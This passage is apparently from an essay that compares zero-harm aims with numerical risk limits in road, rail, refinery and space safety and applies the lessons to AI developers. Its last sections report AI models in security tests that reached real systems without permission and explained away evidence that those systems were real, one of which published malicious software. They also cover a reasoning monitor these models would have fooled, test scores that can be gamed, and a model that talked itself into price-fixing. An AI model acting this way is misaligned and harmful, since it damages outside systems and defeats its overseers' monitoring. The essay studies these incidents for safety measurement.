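The opposite worry is that a zero aim draws so much money that people die for lack of it elsewhere. Elvik's 1999 paper *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* quantified this for Norway. He designed a hypothetical program to implement Vision Zero and estimated that it would prevent about 210 of the country's roughly 300 road deaths a year.

Elvik then estimated how many deaths the full program would cause. Richer people tend to live longer, so a program that makes a country poorer may raise its death rate. He estimated from Norwegian data that one additional person dies for every 25 million to 317 million kroner of lost income (about $3.5 million to $47.5 million at the time). Using the 25 million figure, he calculated that the program would cause 1,355 deaths a year. It would save 210 lives a year on the roads, so Norway would have a net increase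 of 1,145 deaths a year.

The result depends almost entirely on which end of the range one uses. If every 25 million kroner of lost income causes one death, 1,355 deaths imply that the program costs the country about 34 billion kroner a year. At 317 million kroner per death, the same loss would cause only 107 deaths, and the program would save about 100 lives a year overall. The deaths caused would equal the deaths prevented at about 161 million kroner per death, which is well inside Elvik's range. He presented his result as a possibility that advocates of Vision Zero couldn't rule out, and the numbers don't support a stronger claim.

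Critics of this kind of calculation also question the link between income and death. Money spent on required median barriers or alcohol locks is income for the people who make them, so the cost of a safety rule isn't the same as a loss to the whole economy. How long people live also depends on how equally a country shares its income and on many other factors that researchers don't understand well. Elvik conceded that no study fully met the usual standards for proving causation, though he thought the balance of evidence favored a causal link.

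These replies weaken the figure of 1,355, but a simpler version of the objection remains, and it doesn't depend on any theory about income. If the program costs 161 million kroner for each death it prevents, and a hospital could prevent a death for 20 million (an invented figure), a government that chooses the road program lets about eight patients die for each road user it saves. Defenders of Vision Zero can answer that the policy treats compromises over cost as temporary, so a government can delay the most expensive measures. That answer is sound, but it means that planners still have to compare costs.

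The problem also arises mainly when a program tries to prevent the last remaining deaths. In a separate report, Elvik (1999) calculated that measures whose benefits exceeded their costs could prevent about 180 road deaths a year in Norway, and that the country could reduce deaths without spending more than it already did. If the two estimates are comparable, most of the lives his expensive program would save could be saved at a reasonable cost, and saving the rest accounted for most of the program's cost.

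Norway adopted Vision Zero in 2001, and the Norwegian Public Roads Administration now reports about 100 road deaths a year, close to the 90 that Elvik expected from his full program. This doesn't refute his calculation, because Norway took a quarter of a century to get there, while safer cars arrived from abroad. But it shows that a government can hold a zero aim and approach it gradually, without buying every possible measure at once. A later study by Elvik and colleagues found that Norway's road safety policymaking now secures much broader mobilization and commitment than it did before 2002, when the country introduced its action plans. They credit the planning process for this, but say only that the process coincided with the fall in deaths and severe injuries.

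### What AI companies have promised and delivered

AI safety seems far from the point where Elvik's objection would apply. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Publications are a poor measure of spending inside companies, but it is hard to believe that the industry has already taken all the cheap safety measures available to it. A single company can still spend its safety budget badly, for instance by putting too much of it into one conspicuous danger.

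No leading developer has adopted a zero aim for catastrophe in the Swedish sense, so nobody can observe how such an aim would affect a developer's budget. There is better evidence on what happens when a company promises resources for an extremely ambitious safety goal. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. Computing power is the scarcest resource for this kind of research, and the same chips can train or run paid products.

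The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

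According to Kahn, OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant an equal amount each year, or very little for three years and a great deal in the fourth. The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, a team with a fixed allocation that starts at 20 percent of the total will have less than 1 percent by the start of the fourth year.

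The team's leaders accepted its extraordinarily hard goal, so motivation wasn't the obvious weakness. But they had no way to get the chips when someone else in the company wanted them. In that respect they resembled the Swedish councillors more than Sherratt's skeptical builders.

OpenAI has continued safety research in other teams, and larger promises have followed. When the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit foundation that controls it announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to technical ways of making society resilient to AI. The announcement gave no split between the two and no deadline. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety work in late 2026 is more concrete, because those people have changed jobs. To judge how much Anthropic's priorities have changed, outsiders would still need to know how many staff worked on safety before and how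 long the new ones will stay.

The Los Angeles program had an advantage over all of these promises because its budget was public. Consultants could compare what the city had set aside with what it had spent and ask about the $82 million difference. A developer could allow the same check by publishing each year the share of its computing power and research staff devoted to safety, using a fixed definition of what counts. It could do this whether it aimed for zero or for a stated tolerance.

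## Whether the measures get gamed

Publishing a figure lets outsiders check a promise, but it also gives people a reason to make the figure look good. An employer that rewards low injury counts may get fewer injuries or just fewer reports of them, and head office can't easily tell which. A zero target is especially vulnerable to underreporting because one reported injury is enough to miss it.

### How Network Rail lost sight of its injuries

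Network Rail runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. From 2006 it gave certificates to teams that went 100, 200 or 300 days without an injury serious enough to report to the regulator, which made the certificates a zero target in the strict sense. Teams that reached 365 days also got fleeces and mugs. In October 2007 the maintenance division added a safety league table of its 40 local units, and the bottom ten had to explain their ranking to the division's director.

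RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), a study by the rail industry's safety body, explains how the points worked. In 2009–10, a unit lost 50 points for an injury that kept someone off work for more than three days, and could earn up to 60 by investigating it well. Reporting an injury therefore had little effect on a unit's score unless it ended an injury-free run. A 365-day certificate was worth ten points per member of staff, so an average unit of 430 people that lost the certificate because of an injury lost 4,300 points, 86 times the penalty for the injury itself.

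Track workers told RSSB that they paid little attention to the league table, but their managers felt heavy pressure. Supervisors saw their teams' injury-free days posted on notice boards, and some passed the pressure down. Callers to a confidential line described supervisors who withheld overtime from people who reported accidents, or gave them poor shifts. Other workers feared that time off after an accident would count as sickness absence, which could lead in stages to dismissal. An injured worker could keep working despite the injury, or say nothing if the next few days were days off. Some injuries were reported but put in the wrong category, for example when someone came back on light duties.

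Contractors could lose business over their safety records. Network Rail looked at accident rates when it assessed them, and in 2006 it suspended Carillion, a large construction company, from bidding for new work because of poor safety performance. At another contractor, one reportable accident cut the company bonus by 10 to 15 percent.

The recorded accident rate fell, and Network Rail's directors credited better equipment, better working practices and the league tables. They had no formal audit of the figures but used them to set the next target. The rate for 2009–10 appeared to be 0.159 accidents per 100,000 hours worked, so the company set a target of 0.150 for the following year. After it added the missing injuries it knew about, the 2009–10 rate rose to 0.18. Meeting the target therefore required a cut of 17 percent instead of 6 percent, so hiding injuries in one year made the next year's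 target harder to meet honestly. The company also lost the chance to investigate the unreported injuries and learn from them.

RSSB estimated how many reports were missing by comparing major injuries, such as broken bones and amputations, with less serious ones that kept people off work for more than three days. In 2009–10 Network Rail recorded about one less serious injury for every major one. RSSB expected 2.7 to 3, based on the company's earlier records, similar industries and the reports that came in once the problem was known. It concluded that 500 to 600 less serious injuries had gone unreported over five years in the two worst-affected divisions, or 37 to 42 percent of the true total.

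Nobody counted the missing injuries directly, so the estimate depends on the expected ratio being accurate. But accounts in 81 interviews were consistent with the estimate. So was the timing, since underreporting in the maintenance division became common only from the start of 2008–09, about six months after the league table began.

RSSB found no evidence that directors had manipulated the figures for their bonuses, and it doubted that the indirect link between injuries and pay had much effect. It blamed the combination of numerical targets and the company's culture, so banning safety bonuses would not have fixed most of the problem.

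### Thin research on safety incentives

Network Rail is one company, and the wider research is weak. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed manufacturers, reviewed 26 studies and interviewed more than 50 experts and officials for *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). It estimated that 22 percent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. One gave its workers lunch if nobody had lost time to an injury. Of the contract manufacturers whose customers had asked to see their injury rates, 38 percent offered such rewards, compared with 13 percent of those whose customers hadn't.

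Several of the experts warned that these programs could discourage workers from reporting injuries, especially if the injury is easy to hide or the whole team loses its prize over one report. Only two of the 26 studies tested whether incentive programs affect reporting, and both found no effect. But one looked at rewards for safe behavior, which critics mostly don't object to. The other asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, so it depended on their memories and impressions. Three more studies found lower injury rates where employers used incentives of some kind, but underreporting would also lower the recorded rate. Some experts told GAO that the effect is hard to measure because researchers can't see workers' medical records, so they can't identify workers who didn't report their injuries.

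There is slightly better evidence about how employers treat people who get hurt. A study of a large retail chain found signs that drug tests after accidents discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries. Three of four studies found that workers were more likely to report injuries where the safety culture was good, though most of these studies didn't use random samples. I think this evidence supports RSSB's view that culture matters a great deal, but it is too limited to show how often a reward for zero injuries leads people to hide injuries.

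### Whether companies keep the aim and the target apart

Defenders of zero accept part of this criticism. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the vision of zero as a process rather than a target, and concede that the critics would be right about companies that only enforced their old rules more strictly. In *Vision Zero in Workplaces*, Zwetsloot and Kines reply that most of the criticism rests on anecdotes about companies that implemented the idea badly. They want companies to track preventive work instead of accident rates, and describe 14 indicators for this, such as whether teams hold a safety briefing before starting a job.

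A company can aim for zero harm without making zero a target and giving out mugs for 365 days without an accident. But this distinction doesn't defend zero-harm programs if every company that turns the aim into a target is said to have misunderstood it. The programs should be judged by how companies behave after they declare the aim, and Sherratt found zero treated both as an aim and as a target on British building sites.

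Zwetsloot and Kines' own example shows how easily the two are confused. More than 350 Shell employees and contractors died in work-related incidents between 2000 and 2008. The company then introduced 12 Lifesaving Rules, such as wearing a seat belt, as part of its pursuit of "Goal Zero," and told staff that anyone who chose to break them was choosing not to work for Shell. By 2011 its rate of fatal incidents had fallen by 71 percent, compared with 39 percent at other oil and gas companies. Its rate of injuries that led to time off work fell by 40 percent, compared with 21 percent across the sector.

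Zwetsloot and Kines advise companies not to rely on accident rates like these. The fall in fatal incidents is fairly persuasive, because a company can hardly hide a death. The fall in injuries is less persuasive, because a driver who hurts a wrist while breaking a Lifesaving Rule has a strong reason not to report it.

### NASA's one in 100,000

A numerical tolerance doesn't punish the first injury in this way, but whoever estimates the risk can adjust the estimate to fall within the tolerance. The physicist Richard Feynman found something similar at NASA while serving on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched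 a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles.

For the main engines alone, NASA's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, and the managers estimated 1 in 100,000.

NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. They seem to have reported the level of safety they needed as if they had achieved it. A safety officer who looked at past launches found that 121 of nearly 2,900 rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

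NASA also loosened its rules by changing what counted as a failure. At first, it required two sample engines to run without failing for twice as long as the engine it wanted to certify. Then cracks turned up in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which left no safety margin. Some argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time, but nobody had shown that cracks would always grow that slowly.

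Officials reasoned the same way about the rubber seals in the booster rockets, one of which failed on Challenger. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. The designers had never meant the seals to erode, so Feynman took any erosion as a sign that something was wrong.

NASA preferred engineering judgment to numerical limits for crewed flights, so this case didn't directly test a risk tolerance. If NASA had set a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight, the managers' estimate would have been a hundred times below it and the engineers' ten times above it. The limit would have protected the crew only if someone other than the managers had chosen which estimate to use.

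Fudged estimates are also harder to detect than hidden injuries. An investigator can look for an injured worker, but may find no evidence that a risk estimate is far too low until an accident happens, unless someone has kept a record of the higher estimates.

### xAI's limits on two test scores

AI developers seldom state a limit on the probability of harm, so they have more opportunity to game test scores. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has published unusually definite limits. Its *RMF Draft* (2025) suggested a limit of 15 percent on a test of practical virology skills, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent. By August 2025 the company had settled on two other limits, which it kept in its December framework (xAI 2025). It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the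 time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Both limits are clear enough that a model can fail them, but neither is a limit on risk. If every rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 rewordings would more likely than not get one. The answer rate also doesn't reflect what the model knows. A model with expert knowledge of biology and one with hardly any could have the same answer rate, although the expert model's answers would be far more dangerous.

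A model that lies under pressure 49 percent of the time would meet xAI's limit on MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 critique, objects that the test has almost nothing to do with the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute compared company policies that November and found that xAI had tied neither limit to a specific threat or safeguard. Under Koessler and colleagues' method, xAI would have started with the harm and worked back to a test score.

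A developer could also pass such tests without making its model safer, by training it on questions much like those in the test. xAI gives its models a standing instruction not to deceive users. If a developer ran MASK with such an instruction in place, the score might not hold for customers who wrote their own instructions.

A developer could also game the measure by testing more often. Suppose a model really answers 7 percent of restricted questions, which is over xAI's limit, and the test has 100 questions (both figures are invented). The model would pass by luck about 16 percent of the time. If the developer tested five equally unsafe versions on fresh questions and reported only the best result, it would have a passing score to report about 59 percent of the time, without falsifying anything.

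Scores can be misleading even when everyone at the company is honest. xAI acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

Outsiders would struggle to spot selective testing at xAI. The company developed its biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, but the benchmark is internal, and the framework says only that xAI "may" publish results. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. This evidence suggests that developers could choose favorable tests but doesn't show that they do. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic suggests that some have a motive.

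xAI has since changed its approach. In its framework of June 2026, xAI (2026) bases its decision to accept a risk on risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgment of the evidence, with neither of the old figures. The new approach takes account of how likely and how severe a harm would be, so it is closer to a limit on risk. But outsiders could at least have compared a published score with the old limits, and they have no similar way to check an overall judgment.

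### Safeguards against gaming

Britain's rail regulator exposed underreporting at Network Rail by comparing minor injuries with major ones. A bad back is easier to hide than a broken leg, so a sharp fall in minor injuries relative to major ones suggests missing reports. The regulator had mentioned the falling ratio in its papers for 2007–08 and 2008–09, but didn't ask for an analysis until April 2010. From that summer, the ratio in the two worst-affected divisions was back up to 2.7 minor injuries for every major one. Network Rail changed several things around then, so the recovery can't be attributed to any one of them. Outside checks continued, and for Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013), reviewers visited six contractors to examine how they reported injuries.

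For AI, an outside body could keep a secret set of questions, test the version that customers use, and publish every result. It could also compare a developer's scores with how often independent testers get past the safeguards. If the scores improved while the testers succeeded as often as before, the regulator would have a reason to investigate.

People also need a safe way to report what the figures leave out. RSSB promised confidentiality to everyone who used its reporting line, and its board resolved to defend that promise by every available means. Of the 36 people who gave information, 15 were mainly concerned about an injury missing from the official reports. But some managers deliberately kept the notice about the reporting line from their staff, so employees should hear about such a line from someone other than their boss. xAI lets employees report breaches of its framework anonymously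 and promises to protect them from retaliation. But the reports go to the company, so a regulator might never hear of them.

The simplest safeguard is to stop rewarding low injury counts. In 2010–11 Network Rail removed the points for injuries and injury-free days from its league table, leaving ten measures of preventive work. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration bans rewards for low injury rates in a voluntary program that exempts its members from routine inspections. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists rewards the agency prefers, such as T-shirts for members of safety committees and small prizes for safety suggestions.

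People can game these rewards too. Network Rail managers told RSSB that someone had counted each needle in a collection of discarded syringes as a separate hazard removed, which inflated a score but didn't hide an injury.

Even the old league table had one rule worth copying, which covered trains that nearly hit someone working on the track. A unit lost 50 points if only the driver reported the near miss, but gained 100 if the unit's own staff reported it. An AI company could likewise reward a team for each dangerous failure it reported, and mark it down for each one that only outsiders reported.

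## Whether few everyday harms mean few disasters

Even an injury count that nobody has manipulated can be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. Many zero-harm programs assume that when a company reduces cuts and sprains, deaths and explosions fall roughly in proportion. An employer could then prevent catastrophes by working on the small accidents it sees every week. But if the assumption is wrong, the employer may spend years on small accidents while the danger of a large one grows.

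### The accident triangle

The belief that few everyday harms mean few disasters goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. He wrote in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety trainers often draw this as a triangle with the worst accidents at the top. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) says the triangle assumes that injuries of different severity occur in fixed ratios and have the same underlying causes.

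Both assumptions are reasonable for some harms. A worker who trips over a loose cable may bruise a knee or break a hip, and taping down the cable prevents both. RSSB used such a ratio to estimate how many minor injuries Network Rail's staff had left out of the reports.

But a ratio can hold across an industry even when small and large accidents have different causes. Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 98 from slips and hand tools and two from leaks of hot liquid. If better boots and gloves prevent half of the 98, the injury rate falls by 49 percent, but the leaks, which could set fire to the plant, are as frequent as before.

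Swedish road engineers reject the accident triangle when they build roundabouts, because they accept more collisions to prevent deaths. In Construction Management's *Is it time to embrace 'Safety Differently'?*, Billy Hare, a professor at Glasgow Caledonian University, agrees that there is academic evidence that "the causes of a cut are not the causes of a fatality". Harvey, Waterson and Dainty report in *Beyond ConCA* that the safety writers Dekker and Pitzer go further and think traditional safety methods draw attention to trivial risks and so leave organizations exposed to catastrophes.

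### The explosion at Texas City

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and releases in hazardous plants, as distinct from the prevention of everyday injuries. BP came to see the difference after an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 on March 23, 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the fullest account.

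That morning, operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into it without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate alarm never went off. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, the pressure at the bottom of the pipe tripled, and relief valves opened for six minutes. The valves emptied into a drum whose stack was open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

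The drum and stack were of a 1950s design, with no flare to burn off escaping vapor. BP's engineers had proposed adding one in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. Eight earlier serious releases had come from the same stack, and the refinery had investigated only two as safety incidents. In the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. None of these high levels led to an explosion, and nobody reported them.

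BP did have an aim close to zero harm. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker and set up by BP after the explosion, quotes it as "no accidents, no harm to people". But the refinery's bonus plan weighted cost-cutting at 50 percent and safety at 10 percent, and in 2003–04 its only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, in which BP counted a death as one more injury.

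In 2004, three workers died at the refinery in two accidents, and a fire caused $30 million in damage. The fire and one of the deaths had already happened by July, when managers told a visiting executive that the site's injury rate was the "best ever".

The refinery's measures of process safety were getting worse. Leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In 2003, the refinery stopped considering unfinished process-safety repairs and other corrective work when it set bonuses. The share of this work completed fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety warned colleagues in 2004 that process-safety incidents were easy to ignore because they were rare.

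Consultants who surveyed the staff in late 2004 found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a disaster. On March 15, 2005, the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. On March 17, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that their safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

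According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a BP safety executive said that senior leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. This is the best evidence from Texas City that a reassuring figure did harm, because it affected a decision. The injury rate was far from the only cause of the disaster. BP had ordered deep budget cuts, the refinery had too few trained staff, and the operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The executives also had plenty of other warnings, but the improved injury rate gave them a reason to discount those warnings.

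Baker's panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and found that the company had mistakenly treated falling injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. A naphtha fire at one of the five refineries, in Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers in 2022. The Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that the board's report on that fire referred back to Texas City. The federal workplace regulator had made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare disasters.

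BP's aim of no accidents covered explosions as well as minor injuries, so the wording of the aim was not the problem. Managers judged their progress by the harm they could count, a mistake they could also have made with a numerical tolerance. But a zero aim that covers every accident makes the mistake easier, because minor injuries will always dominate the count. Sweden's road policy avoids this by leaving minor injuries out.

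In 2010, five years after Texas City, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean. Eleven workers died. Managers from both companies had flown out that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That was a real achievement, but it had no bearing on whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold. Transocean later told its shareholders that, going by its injury statistics, 2010 had been its best year for safety.

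### Mostly chance

These disasters show that a low injury rate can precede a catastrophe, but not how often it does, because nobody investigates the refineries with low injury rates that never explode. To find out whether injuries and deaths usually rise and fall together, researchers have to compare them across many workplaces.

Hallowell and colleagues did this with 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They studied the total recordable incident rate, which American companies have used as their main measure of safety for almost 50 years. It counts every injury or illness that needs more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked, or about 100 full-time workers for a year. A cut that needs four stitches counts as much as a death. (The article gives the size of the data as 3.26 trillion hours. This would mean that the ten companies had about 109 million full-time workers,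 so the true figure was probably in the billions.)

"The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance" found no discernible association between the recordable injury rate (TRIR) and deaths. It also found that 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the injury rate was random, and that a company needed more than 100 months of data before its past rate could help predict its future rate.

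The randomness comes from how rare injuries are at a single company. If 100 workers have a true average of one recordable injury a year, they will have none in about 37 percent of years and two or more in about 26 percent, with no change in how safely they work. An employer that paid a bonus for every injury-free year would pay it more than a third of the time by luck alone. A company with 50 workers and no injuries in a year could still have a true rate of up to 7.7 per 200,000 hours. A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year, to distinguish a rate of 0.95 from one of 1.05.

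This is strong evidence against judging a company by its yearly injury rate. It is weaker evidence that minor injuries and deaths have different causes, because a measure that is almost all noise could hide the connection even if they shared the same causes. The article also doesn't report the number of deaths in the data or how strong a link the analysis could have detected. Most deaths in construction happen one at a time, so the study has little bearing on explosions.

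Companies should therefore measure the safety of dangerous work directly. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, propose that inspectors look for tasks with enough energy to kill someone, such as lifting a heavy load, and record how many have a safeguard that works even if a worker makes a mistake. A company can collect this information every day without waiting for injuries.

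### Contractors with and without a zero program

If zero programs distract companies from deadly risks, we might expect companies with them to have more serious accidents. Sherratt and Dainty's *UK construction safety* (2017) compared 20 of Britain's largest contractors, using official accident data for the four years to 2014–15. The figures below come from Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critique by a firm of accident investigators.

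| | Zero program | No zero program |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 11 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | About 7 | About 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that a worker was marginally more likely to have a serious accident on a large site whose contractor had a zero program, though they urged caution. The difference could easily be due to chance. If injuries are independent and the rounded rates are exact, the true rate for the zero group could be from about 6 percent lower to 45 percent higher than the rate for the other group, at 95 percent confidence. Turnover is also a rough substitute for hours worked, since a company that builds expensive offices may employ fewer people for each £1 billion than one that digs tunnels.

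A more serious weakness is that Sherratt and Dainty relied on contractors' websites to decide which ones had zero programs. Sherratt's earlier research had found that the version of zero on site differed from the one at head office. Companies may also adopt zero programs because their work is dangerous or their record is bad, in which case the accidents would have led to the program.

Neucom argues that three of the four deaths happened at one contractor, Laing O'Rourke, and that the study put it in the wrong group. The study named no companies, so this is an inference. Laing O'Rourke's board had signed up to a program called Mission Zero, but Neucom doubts it existed in practice on many of the company's sites. Moving the company to the other group would leave one death among the contractors with zero programs and three among the rest.

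Neucom's argument shows how little the count of deaths can prove, but its corrected count is no more reliable than the original. Neucom favors zero programs, and much of its evidence that Laing O'Rourke didn't really have one comes from inquiries into the deaths. To classify the companies fairly, Neucom would have to examine the other 19 just as closely. Reclassifying Laing O'Rourke would also move its injuries and turnover to the other group, and nobody can calculate the new rates without those figures.

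The three deaths are more informative as individual cases. John Green, the company's head of safety, said that the projects involved had been "performing well on safety" and that such deaths always come as a surprise. But a safety inspector said of one death that the company had done nothing about a trend of workers doing tasks they weren't trained or authorized to do. Another inspector said that two of the company's subsidiaries could easily have prevented a death if they had acted on earlier warnings. As at Texas City, there had been warnings about particular dangers, which a general impression of good performance could hide.

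### What an empty record rules out

An AI developer has even less evidence to work with than a construction company, because there has never been an AI catastrophe on the scale defined at the start. A short calculation shows how much reassurance that absence justifies.

If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest yearly chance that a record of n years without a catastrophe doesn't rule out at 95 percent confidence.

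| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly chance not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe since then rule out only a yearly risk above about 53 percent. Showing from the record alone that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

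Counting each developer separately doesn't lower the limit for the world as a whole. Five developers with four years each without a disaster have 20 such years between them, which lowers the limit for each developer to 14 percent a year. But five independent risks of 14 percent combine to the same 53 percent.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. After five years without a catastrophe, the yearly risk could be 45 percent or one in a billion, and narrowing that range requires other evidence. Similarly, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before the Challenger disaster. That record was consistent with a risk as high as 12 percent per flight, and it did not support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers got much closer to the true risk by looking at how the parts behaved.

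The calculation also favors AI because it assumes that the risk stays the same. A clean record with 2023 models is weak evidence that much more capable models are safe, just as a refinery's clean record is weak evidence of safety once its pipes have corroded. A clean record is no evidence about the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe any other record.

Baker's panel likewise warned that time without a disaster at a refinery "is not necessarily an indication that all is well" and that it can make people complacent, because they forget what their safety systems are for.

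### Warning signs for AI

AI developers therefore need to measure something other than catastrophes. The nearest equivalent of an injury rate would be the share of conversations in which a model gives a false, rude or forbidden answer. Developers have so many conversations to measure that chance would barely affect the figure. But they don't know whether a model that seldom gives such answers is also less likely to cause a disaster.

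The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends two kinds of measure for process safety. Leading indicators track preventive work, such as whether staff inspect equipment on time. Lagging indicators track failures that fall short of a disaster, such as leaks. An AI developer could use leading indicators such as how many known weaknesses it has fixed on schedule and how often someone has checked that a test environment is cut off from the internet. It could also count the times a model got out of a test environment, which would be a lagging indicator.

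Several AI models reached systems outside their test environments in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations during security tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case and explained all four. Each time, the testers had asked a model to break into a practice target and told it that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

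Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it also blamed the models, which had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic also edited the record of the worst case to make it clearer that the systems were real, and reran Mythos 5 from there. The model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

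The accident triangle has some support here. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both faults. In one case, a model talked itself into price-fixing in a business exercise after calling the practice unethical. Small and serious AI failures can therefore have the same cause, so the small ones are worth investigating. But the milder cases didn't show how bad the next ones would be, and Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe.

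Counting such incidents is no more useful than counting sprains. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found the four incidents and nothing else as serious. The incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated a badly configured test of this kind, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Most of the 481 million runs had never given a model the opportunity to do so. A developer that published only the one-in-69-million figure would be making BP's mistake, even though the figure was accurate.

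Even a good outcome can be luck. In one of the four cases, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the systems as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. A company that credited the model's judgment for this outcome would have learned the wrong lesson, like the refinery operators who had overfilled the tower many times without an explosion.

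A near miss can show which safeguards failed and which were still in place. In these tests, the isolation and the models' own judgment had failed, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic found that the safeguards it uses in one of its released models would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. But one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the worst case, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to the same mistaken conclusion, that the systems were simulated.

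The incidents disprove any claim that such models would never attack real systems without permission, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. For people to lose control of AI altogether, a model would probably have to do things that Anthropic saw no sign of here, such as hiding what it had done, working with other models or pursuing goals of its own. That is only mildly reassuring, because by the formula above, seven independent runs without concealment rule out only a concealment rate above about 35 percent. Four of the seven runs were also repeats of the same test, so they may not be independent.

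The number of known incidents could also rise next year because developers run more tests or search their records better. Anthropic found its fourth case only while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. A target of zero escapes would give a developer's staff a good reason to stop looking for them.

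## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough to set a limit

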